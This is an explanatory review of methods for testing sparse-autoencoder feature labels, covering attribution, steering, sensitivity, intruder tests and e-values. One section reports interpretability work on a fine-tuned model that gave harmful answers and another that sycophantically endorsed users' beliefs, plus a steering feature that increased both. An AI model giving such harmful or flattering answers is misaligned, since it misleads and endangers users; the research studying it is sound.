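| Two numbers that are always equal | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 and 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit-gradient covariance |

The last row also shows a weakness of attribution. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the others, so the true average effect is −0.5. The linear probe happens to give the right value here, but attribution gives twice that. Attribution is reliable only if the output changes at a fairly constant rate throughout the edit.

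### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested one SAE each for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts covered eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and another 1,755 to measure the features' effects. In most comparisons, they grouped prompts by task, answer and length, so that a feature couldn't do well merely because its activation differed between answers.

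For one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The researchers ranked 39 features for this task with FDFI, an activation-based importance measure that accounts for correlations between features. Ablating the top feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the vector removed was only a quarter as long, so this feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". Gradients predicted both changes closely. The example is only an illustration, because the researchers chose it from tasks on which attribution had already done better than FDFI.

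The table's sign columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the answer's log-probability. The last column compares, at the median, the attribution of a unit of steering with the linear probe's coefficient.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, linear probe | Attribution as a share of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
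| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The linear probe got fewer than half of the signs right, which is worse than chance, because it used only the last token, while many features fire only earlier in the prompt. For these features it predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a miss. Linear probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 34% to 54% of features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, and for about 16% in Llama. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of these disagreements.

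For steering, the researchers also selected 380 cases in which the linear probe's coefficient was especially large. In every case, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the effect measured after a small push. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large.

Attribution became less accurate as the push grew. When the push equaled the feature's peak activation, the measured effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected features. At five times the peak, it differed by that much for 65% to 74%. The output score used to select steering features is computed with an even larger push, so a gradient would predict it poorly.

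Guo and colleagues then tested which method best identifies the feature with the strongest steering effect. Across 28 combinations of model and task, attribution ranked that feature first in all 28 when the push was small, in 16 when it equaled the peak activation, and in 5 when it was five times the peak. FDFI ranked it first in 4, 3 and 2 combinations, respectively. Random choice would succeed in about 3.

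Sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution also had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation or a rank test in all 28 combinations. Their effects were larger than those of the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero once the researchers allowed for variation between tasks. The better activation-based methods may therefore still find features that matter, even if they can't predict what each one does.

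### What more inputs and gradients can add

Proposition 1 limits what activations can show about a feature's effects without further assumptions, but they still provide some evidence. Probe inputs that vary more properties also tend to vary the activations in more directions, so fewer functions fit the data. Researchers who have the model's weights can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt instead of inferring the slope from data. The gradient gives the feature's effect to first order, but they still have to run the model to find the effect of a larger intervention.

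Computing a gradient also requires choosing an output. Attribution can show that a feature lowers the probability of "Turkish", but not which other tokens it affects most. Attribution is therefore more useful for testing a proposed label than for writing one.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that activations can help identify influential features when combined with other evidence. They told Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements incorrectly, and studied an existing linear probe for truth. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each one's decoder direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

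Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the linear probe flipped it on about 6%, and ablating random features flipped it on 1%. When the features were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the first two rates were 12% and 8.5%, so the gap between them was about half as large.

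They also chose 16 features without using the model's gradients, by combining how well each feature matched the linear probe's weights with how active it was. These features flipped 17.6% of answers. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide, but the activations contained much of the missing information.

### OpenAI's move to attribution

OpenAI has changed how it looks for features behind unwanted behaviour. Its researchers used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, select the features whose activations had changed most, and then steer with each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features with the largest changes need not cause the behaviour, so the first step can discard the ones that do. They instead select features by attribution:

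$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, and $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts. The vector $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a completion, and this loss falls as the completion becomes more likely. With the minus sign, the first factor measures how much moving along $d_i$ would favour the completion. The second measures how much more of that direction is present than usual. The product is zero if the direction is present at its usual strength or if moving along it has no effect on the loss. The researchers average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the same average computed for a completion of that prompt that lacks the behaviour.

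One test used 35 pairs of completions to study a model that had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had begun to give harmful answers on other subjects. A second test used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both tests, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and had a larger average effect.

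However, the comparison changed the data as well as the method. The activation differences came from comparing two models, whereas the attributions came from comparing two completions by one model, so some of the improvement may be due to better-matched data. The attribution formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder, so it can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature that never fired.

The same feature had the highest attribution in both tests. The natural texts that activated it most strongly were political arguments, and its top logit-lens tokens included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it made the writing aggressive and inflammatory. The researchers report a 53% increase in misaligned answers and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. A label based on the activating texts, such as "political argumentation", would not have suggested either increase.

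### Features that detect a property but barely control it

A feature can closely track the cause of a behaviour and still be a poor way to control that behaviour. An informal case study posted online in 2026 fine-tuned a small Gemma model on conversations that began with numerical personality scores, such as 0.90 for neuroticism, and contained replies expressing the personality those scores described. After training, several features correlated with the neuroticism score at around 0.9, so they looked like internal controls for the trait.

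To check, the author built a steering direction from the difference between activations on anxious and calm prompts, and confirmed that it changed the personality of the model's replies. The author then ranked all the SAE's features by how well their decoder directions matched this one. The features that responded to the number had a median rank of 7,695, and none was in the top 32. Features that responded to anxious rather than calm language had a median rank of 70, and 11 were in the top 32. The author found a similar separation in four layers.

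The method partly creates this contrast, because the second group of features and the steering direction both came from comparing anxious prompts with calm ones. The result for the number-reading features is more informative. They seem to register the score as a number, which the model must convert into a style of writing elsewhere. For refusal, the features that detected the relevant requests overlapped substantially with those that steered the behaviour, so the two kinds of features aren't always separate.

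A steering direction that works also usually doesn't contain the feature with the matching label. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering directions for 950 concepts into SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Inaccurate labels could explain some of these failures, since a direction may contain the right feature under the wrong label.

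*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes features in Gemma 2 that distinguish films, songs, cities and basketball players the model can recall facts about from those it can't. Steering with these features also shifted the model's yes-or-no answers about its own knowledge.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B. The best one separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not improve the model's judgement about when to decline a question. Ablating 200 features together had a large effect compared with ablating random features. But when another language model checked the answers, wrong answers about known names had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The ablation had made the model invent more, which would not have been clear from a significance test alone.

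### Effects within a feature's natural range

The original Gemma features steer the model strongly, but Che and Li (2026) showed in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that this depends on extreme values. They reproduced the published steering with the unknown-name feature by adding a vector about twice as long as the model's own activation, and the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%.

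They then changed the feature at the name's last token only. Setting it to about the 95th percentile of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the value reached in the published steering raised the share by 12 points. The feature's usual activations therefore have little effect on whether the model declines, at least through this token.

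Che and Li also exchanged values between pairs of matched questions. Let $D_{qv}$ be the share of questions that the model declines. Here $q$ is 1 for questions about unknown names and 0 for questions about known ones, and $v$ shows in the same way which kind of question the feature's value came from. Then

$$R_{\text{install}} = \frac{D_{01}-D_{00}}{D_{11}-D_{00}}, \qquad R_{\text{remove}} = \frac{D_{11}-D_{10}}{D_{11}-D_{00}}$$

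$R_{\text{install}}$ and $R_{\text{remove}}$ are both shares of the natural difference between the two kinds of question. $R_{\text{install}}$ is the share that appears when the unknown name's value replaces the known name's, and $R_{\text{remove}}$ is the share that disappears in the opposite swap. The table also includes two dense directions, each the difference between average activations for known and unknown names, and a set of features for whether a verb should be singular or plural.

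| What the researchers exchanged | Model | $R_{\text{install}}$ | $R_{\text{remove}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 verb-agreement features | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Neither name feature had any effect clearly different from zero. Natural values can account for nearly all of a behaviour, as they do for the verb-agreement set. But that set has 147 features across six sites in the network, an obvious advantage over one feature at a single site.

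In Llama, installing the direction's value almost reproduces the behaviour, but removing it changes little, perhaps because later parts of the network compensate or other tokens carry the same information. Both swaps are necessary because removing it alone would have suggested that the direction was unimportant.

Another test used questions that named the same thing in two ways, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the more common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points and increased the activation of the known-name feature. Copying the whole activation vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The vector at that position therefore contained the information the model needed, but the feature alone did not provide it.

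### One feature, different effects in different contexts

Even a feature that the model uses may not push the output in a fixed direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to study this. The method removes one feature in up to 64 contexts and records how the logits of the whole vocabulary change in each. It uses the SAE's reconstruction both with and without the feature, so reconstruction error doesn't contribute to the difference.

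The researchers scale each change to length one, which gives a direction $v_c$ for each context $c$. For $n$ contexts, they calculate the average similarity between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'} v_c\cdot v_{c'}$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature changes the output in the same way everywhere. If the value is low, the changes may still follow a simple pattern, so the method checks whether they lie along one line with opposite signs, form a few separate clusters, or span only a small number of dimensions.

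Hoang and colleagues expected the result to depend on a feature's role. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to stable information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the context supplies. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another. It affects the next token in both, but no list of promoted tokens would describe it.

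To find value-like features, they used a task about which country a city is in. A learned mask selected the features needed to make the model give one city's country for another. For pointer-like features, they used three tasks built on arbitrary material:

- repeat the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words
- give the label that the prompt has assigned to a pair of words
- complete a rule about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"

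A fourth task, translating words after a few examples, mixes the two roles because the prompt sets the operation but the vocabulary has to come from the model's training. In these four tasks, the researchers kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, and on at least 90% of queries in nearly all groups of prompts.

They applied the method to three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Across four tasks, they selected 239 features, counting a feature again if it appeared in another task or SAE. Only three had a single consistent direction, and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the method's categories.

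These features still affected the model's performance. In one SAE, ablating all nine features selected for the word-label task at once reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active random features left it at 93.6% on average.

A single direction was also rare among value-like features, occurring in 25 of the 10,632 with enough data. But depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of them had effects in a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the features from the other tasks. This fits the expected difference between the two roles, though neither kind of feature usually offers one reliable direction for steering.

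The selection criteria probably exaggerate the contrast. To count as pointer-like, a feature had to stay active while the correct answer changed, which favours features that aren't tied to one answer. The value-like group seems too broad, since in one SAE it contained 12,900 features, about a fifth of the total, and many of these may have little to do with countries.

The measure is also strict because it covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing the apology feature always lowers the logit of "sorry" by 1, but also causes other changes with a total size of 2 that are unrelated from one text to the next. The similarity between any two texts would be only $1/(1^2+2^2) = 0.2$, despite the consistent effect on "sorry". To test a specific label, a researcher should also measure the logit of the word that the label predicts. For a suspected copying feature, this is the word to be copied in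 each text. Its logit could fall every time the researcher removes the feature, even if the overall changes shared no direction.

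## Testing an interpretation on new inputs

Suppose a labeller has ten texts that strongly activate a feature and considers a thousand possible descriptions of them. If a wrong description has a 50% chance of fitting any one text, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting all ten, so on average one wrong description will fit them all. Because the labeller picks a description for its fit to those ten texts, that fit can't also count as evidence for it. On ten new texts, the same wrong description would again have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting them all.

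*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a related trap in automatic searches for the token that goes with a feature. A natural score is how much more common a token is where the feature fires than in the text as a whole. If the feature fires $f$ times among $N$ tokens and catches all $c$ occurrences of the token, the score is

$$\frac{c/f}{c/N} = \frac{N}{f}$$

The number of occurrences cancels out, so a token that appeared once and activated the feature by luck scores the same as one that activated it fifty times. A second set of texts would usually expose the lucky match. The paper therefore uses 60% of its 1,200 text sequences to train the SAE, 20% to choose each feature's concept and 20% to test that choice.

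### A test sequence

A test starts with a prediction that could fail. For the apology feature, the prediction might be that the activation reaches 5 somewhere in every text whose writer apologises and stays below 5 in all other texts. This cut-off is half of the feature's peak activation on the original examples, a common but arbitrary choice. The researcher should set it before running the new texts, because some cut-off will often separate two small groups of texts by chance.

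The next step is to write new texts, some that fit the interpretation and some that don't. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) note that automatic labels tend to be too broad. They choose negative sentences that resemble the positive ones, because these are better at exposing a wrong label. For a feature labeled as apologies, such sentences could include condolences, "a sorry state of affairs" and reports of someone else's apology.

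Suppose the feature fires on 16 of 20 new apologies and on 9 of 20 near misses. Its sensitivity is 80%, though with so few texts the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. It doesn't fire on only 11 of the near misses (55%), so the label "apologies" is wrong or incomplete. If most of the nine near misses that activate it contain "sorry" and the four missed apologies don't, "the word 'sorry'" looks like a better label. Testing that label requires new texts, because it was chosen using these 40.

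If the label also includes a claim about the model's behaviour, the last step is to intervene on the feature. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), an SAE study of a physics model, calls a feature a candidate if it is associated with a concept in one set of data, validated if the association also holds in an independent set and against matched controls, and causal only if removing it and writing it in also have the expected effects. The removal should leave other features' contributions intact. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore subtracts only the feature's own contribution, since erasing its whole decoder direction would also erase other features' contributions along that direction. It compares the result with the removal of three control features of similar average activation.

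### Labels that claim too much or too little

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* set out this two-sided test in 2023 for OpenAI's labels of neurons in GPT-2 XL. A Type I error occurs when the neuron doesn't fire on an input that fits the label, and a Type II error when it fires on an input that doesn't fit.

The researchers sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one into a sentence. To find Type II errors, they searched a large corpus for passages where the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each passage fit the label.

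On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its label, and 50% of its firings were on strings that fitted. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but did not fire on "Thursday" in another, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels still carried information, since randomly assigned labels scored zero.

The simulation scores did not predict these errors. Among the 300 neurons, their correlation with the two-sided score was −0.1, although limiting the sample to high scores makes a correlation harder to detect. The paper explains the failure with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each label on five top examples and five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts exposes the mistake is only about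 0.5%. When the test texts are based on the label instead, half of them contain "2001".

The researchers also tested the labels by changing neurons' values. For a neuron with a label about years, they could use the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with its value on a prompt about another year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons causally represented the concepts in their labels. This is a demanding test for a single neuron, because other neurons may carry the same information.

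### New text without a label

When a feature doesn't activate on text written from its label, the label may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) distinguish these explanations by testing features without using labels.

To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers ran 2 million tokens of text through the model and collected 15 examples for each feature, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. Each example contained the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini the examples, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write ten new texts that kept what the examples shared and varied in the ways they varied. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which the feature fires. Adding an automatically generated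 label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

Their most detailed analysis covers an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features fired on most of the new texts. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. So a feature can have coherent examples and a label that looks accurate, yet fail to fire on many texts that seem to belong with those examples.

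The writing model could also have caused the misses, so human annotators compared texts with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. They saw only features with high interpretability scores.

| Text shown to the annotator | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text on which the feature didn't fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Another real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
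| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

Only one of the 62 failed texts looked unrelated. With samples this small, the true gap between 79% and 83% could be more than 15 points, but bad writing can't explain most of the misses. A feature may also respond consistently to something narrower that the annotators don't notice, in which case the feature is reliable but its apparent meaning is wrong.

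A new text shared a run of five or more tokens with an original example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two original examples, so the new texts were not copies.

### Sensitivity in wider SAEs

Tian and colleagues then compared SAEs of different widths. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The share of missed texts therefore roughly doubled. The decline in sensitivity remained after adjusting for how often features fire.

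They also report a decline in seven types of smaller SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid problems of scale. The size of this decline is less certain, because the study excludes features that often fail to fire on their own shortened examples. Before this exclusion, the paper's summary table for Gemma gives an average of 0.918 with 4,000 features and between 0.776 and 0.893 with 65,000. After it, the average is about 0.98 for both sizes. In these SAEs, much of the decline may come from features that need more context than a short excerpt provides.

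The exclusions also limit the Gemma Scope result. They removed 51% of the features examined in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones. The comparison also left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens. The averages therefore describe fairly common features that work on short texts.

A feature's sensitivity, or how often it stays active when a text that activates it is paraphrased, may depend more on $k$, the number of features the SAE can keep active, than on the SAE's width. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. They measured sensitivity mainly for features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of tokens. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width changed it by less than two percentage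 points.

Their explanation is that many of these features only just make it into the top $k$, so a small change in wording can lead another feature to replace them. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. A researcher who finds a miss in a TopK SAE should check how far the feature was from the cut-off on the original text.

Tian and colleagues found that, at a given width, SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity, while Huang and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different models, activation functions and kinds of new text, and no experiment has yet shown which of these explains the disagreement.

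### Finding the odd text out

Paulo and Belrose (2026) also use no labels in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, but they test whether a reader can recognise what activates a feature after seeing only examples. In their intruder test, the reader sees five 32-token texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. All five have highlighted tokens, which are the activating tokens in those four texts and random tokens in the intruder.

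The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for a small model. They averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Their average rose to 78% when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. They scored below 30% on one feature in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

In a variant, all five texts activate the feature, but one, the intruder, comes from a different decile of activation strength. If every feature only detected whether something was present, the intruder would be impossible to find. When the intruder was a weak example among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time, so strong and weak activations often differ in content. It found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance, perhaps because one of the weak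 examples looked more out of place.

A cheaper method replaces the reader with a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together. It checks whether a new activating text is closer to other activating texts than to texts that don't activate the feature. Fine-tuning the embedding model to take the highlighting into account raised the correlation between these scores and human intruder scores from 0.42 to 0.78.

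The intruder test doesn't require a written label, so it avoids labelling errors and works for features that are hard to put into words. But it shows only that a feature's examples have something recognisable in common. If the examples are all apologies containing "sorry", the test doesn't show by itself whether the feature responds to the word or to the apology. A non-activating intruder such as "a sorry state of affairs", which contains the word but isn't an apology, would make the test more informative.

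### Searching for counterexamples

A researcher can look for counterexamples to a label instead of measuring how often it holds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, whose insertion and paraphrase tests came up earlier, first specifies that a genuine reasoning feature should fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay inactive on phrases such as "therefore" when no reasoning is present, and stay active when a paraphrase keeps the logic.

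The insertion test checks the second requirement. The researchers placed three trigger tokens at the start of a web text, spread them through it, or replaced random words with them. They also inserted two-word and three-word sequences, and single tokens with the words that usually precede them, because a feature might respond to "down" only after "Let's break". The insertions should have little effect on a feature correctly labeled as detecting reasoning, but should strongly activate one that detects the phrase.

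For features that survived, Gemini's search could stop once it had three non-reasoning texts that activated the feature and three paraphrases that did not. Even a good feature might fail this test, because one that activated on 90% of paraphrases would still miss three in about 30 attempts on average. Running the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning would show how strong the failure of all 248 features is as evidence about reasoning in particular. The paper limits its conclusion to single features, since reasoning could be spread over many of them.

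*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates a broader search. GPT-5 reads ten top-activating examples for a feature, proposes four explanations, and tests an explanation by writing a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. Based on the measured activation, it accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and writes another text to find out why the prediction failed. The cycle repeats until every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or it reaches the turn limit.

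Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate on the agent's texts with "won't" and "don't", so the label was narrowed to the ending of "can't". The agent also confirmed that a feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on code that locks a shared resource, in Python, C++ and Java. That feature did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door," so it depends on more than the word "lock".

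Han and colleagues scored the labels in two ways, using ten features from each of four layers in each of three models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a label that activate the feature to at least half its original peak. It averaged 0.59 over the 12 layers, compared with 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on held-out texts, improved less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

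Generative accuracy measures only whether text written from a label activates the feature, so it favours narrow labels. If a feature fires on every negative contraction, the label "can't" would get a perfect score despite leaving out "won't" and "don't". The smaller gain in predictive accuracy is therefore the better guide to how much the labels improved.

The agent also writes most of its texts to test one explanation at a time, so it could accept both "apologies" and "the word 'sorry'" for the same feature. It learns more from a text for which the explanations predict different responses. If two of four explanations predict a response and two don't, one clear result rules out two of them, and a second text can leave just one.

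### Checking the result after every new text

New texts are easy to get, so a researcher may keep adding them until the result looks convincing. With ordinary p-values, this makes false positives more likely. In *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ly, Boehm and colleagues simulated 5,000 experiments with no real effect and checked the p-value after each of 200 steps. The p-value fell below 0.05 at least once in 43% of the experiments.

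An e-value avoids this problem. It starts at 1 and grows as evidence against the null hypothesis accumulates. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the apology feature fires on at most half of all apologies, and the researcher expects the true figure to be 90%. Each new apology multiplies the e-value by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.5} = 1.8 \ \text{ if the feature fires}, \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.2 \ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

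| New apology | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E-value | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |

For a 5% false positive rate, the researcher can stop as soon as the e-value reaches $1/0.05 = 20$, here at the ninth text. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) explain the guarantee as a betting game in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. If the feature really fires on half of all apologies, the average multiplier is $0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1$, so each text is a fair bet. A player who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often they check their balance or when they stop.

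The guess of 90% has to be made before seeing the data. A poor guess slows the test but doesn't invalidate it. Each text must also be drawn independently from the same population of apologies, so nine paraphrases of one apology would not qualify. The near misses need a separate test.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies e-values to ablation. For each feature, the evidence accumulates over pairs of runs with and without the ablation, and the null hypothesis is that the model doesn't need the feature for the task. As Enkhbayar points out, ablation alone doesn't solve the problem of testing thousands of features at once. Khera therefore uses e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values that works however the features are correlated. With $K$ features, it finds the largest $k$ for which

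$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}$$

where $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, and selects the top $k$ features.

Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. At $\alpha = 0.05$, six features passed, so each had an e-value of at least $89/(6 \times 0.05) \approx 297$. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs selected none from the same data, though they test whether a feature predicts a label, not whether the model depends on it. On an artificial task with known answers, Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten runs. Passing this test shows that ablating a feature affects the model's performance on the task, but not that the feature's label is right.

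When an agent searches for failures, its estimate of the failure rate needs a further correction because the texts it tests are not a representative sample. Suppose 10% of apologies lack the word "sorry" and the feature misses 60% of those but none of the others. It then misses 6% of all apologies. An agent that notices the pattern and draws half of its texts from the difficult group would see a miss rate of 30%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) corrects for this in tests that intervene on a model. It weights each result by the test's probability under the original sampling plan divided by its probability under the agent's plan. In the apology example, the difficult texts get a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, which brings the estimate back to 6%. Asiaee combines the weights with intervals that stay valid under repeated checking, provided that the agent chooses each test before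 seeing its result.

### When a language model writes and judges the tests

Statistical corrections don't help if the test texts reproduce the labeller's mistake. Suppose a language model labels a feature "apologies" without noticing that every example contains "sorry". It will probably use the word in nearly all the new apologies it writes for the test too. Even a very large e-value then gives no evidence about whether the feature activates on apologies without the word.

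Several of these studies have little protection against this. In Han and colleagues' system, GPT-5 filled every role. In the reasoning study, Gemini 3 Pro proposed each hypothesis, wrote the counterexamples and interpreted the results. If Gemini dropped part of the reasoning from a paraphrase, its mistake would count as a failure of the feature. The activations are measured, so the weak points are which texts the model writes and whether they fit the label.

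Some weaknesses of generated test inputs are known. In the 2023 neuron study, a manual check found that over 95% of GPT-3.5's sentences were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because a model that processes tokens has no direct access to their letters, so the researchers used a simple program for the spelling labels. Tian and colleagues found that in about 30% of their generated texts, the word meant to activate the feature appeared within the first six tokens, and that these texts failed more often. The generated texts also resembled one another more than natural examples did, with 27.9% of generated pairs sharing at least two consecutive tokens, compared with 18.0% of natural pairs.

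Adding a second language model as judge may not help much. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests, four strong models' scores correlated at about 0.76 to 0.84 with human scores, but mostly at 0.85 to 0.90 with each other. The models may share tendencies that people don't. The gap could also come from noise in the human scores, which were based on 10 to 20 trials per feature, compared with 100 for the models.

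It is safer to write and check the test texts using methods that fail in different ways. A program can check spelling or confirm that "sorry" is absent. A fixed design, such as the eight apology texts, makes the writer cover combinations it would otherwise miss. People who haven't seen the activations can judge whether each text fits the label.

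## Are individual features stable enough to interpret?

A label can pass every test on new inputs and still describe something the language model doesn't use, because the features an SAE learns depend on its size, sparsity and random starting weights. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites an earlier experiment on Llama 3 8B in which SAEs trained on identical data from different starting weights shared only 30% of their features. If the apology feature appears in one SAE but not in the next, a careful study of it may reveal more about one training run than about the model.

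### Feature absorption

Training can leave gaps in a feature that otherwise fits its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied spelling features in Gemma 2 2B in *A is for Absorption* (2024). One feature in layer 3 fires on most tokens that begin with "S". It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the model's activations detects its first letter. A narrower feature for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens fires instead.

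The researchers prompted the model to name a word's first letter and ablated features at that word. For "short", ablating the narrower feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of that feature along the linear probe's "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The narrower feature's decoder direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's does. But the narrower feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction, a phenomenon Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

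The pressure towards sparsity explains why it happens. Let $a$ and $b$ be directions of length one, at right angles, for "starts with S" and "short". When both are present, an SAE can reconstruct their sum exactly in two ways:

$$a+b \;=\; 1\cdot a + 1\cdot b \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first way uses two features with a total activation of 2. The second uses one merged feature with an activation of about 1.41, which reduces both the L0 and L1 penalties. Since "short" always begins with "S", merging the features introduces no error. In a toy model with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the SAE's feature for the common one stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present.

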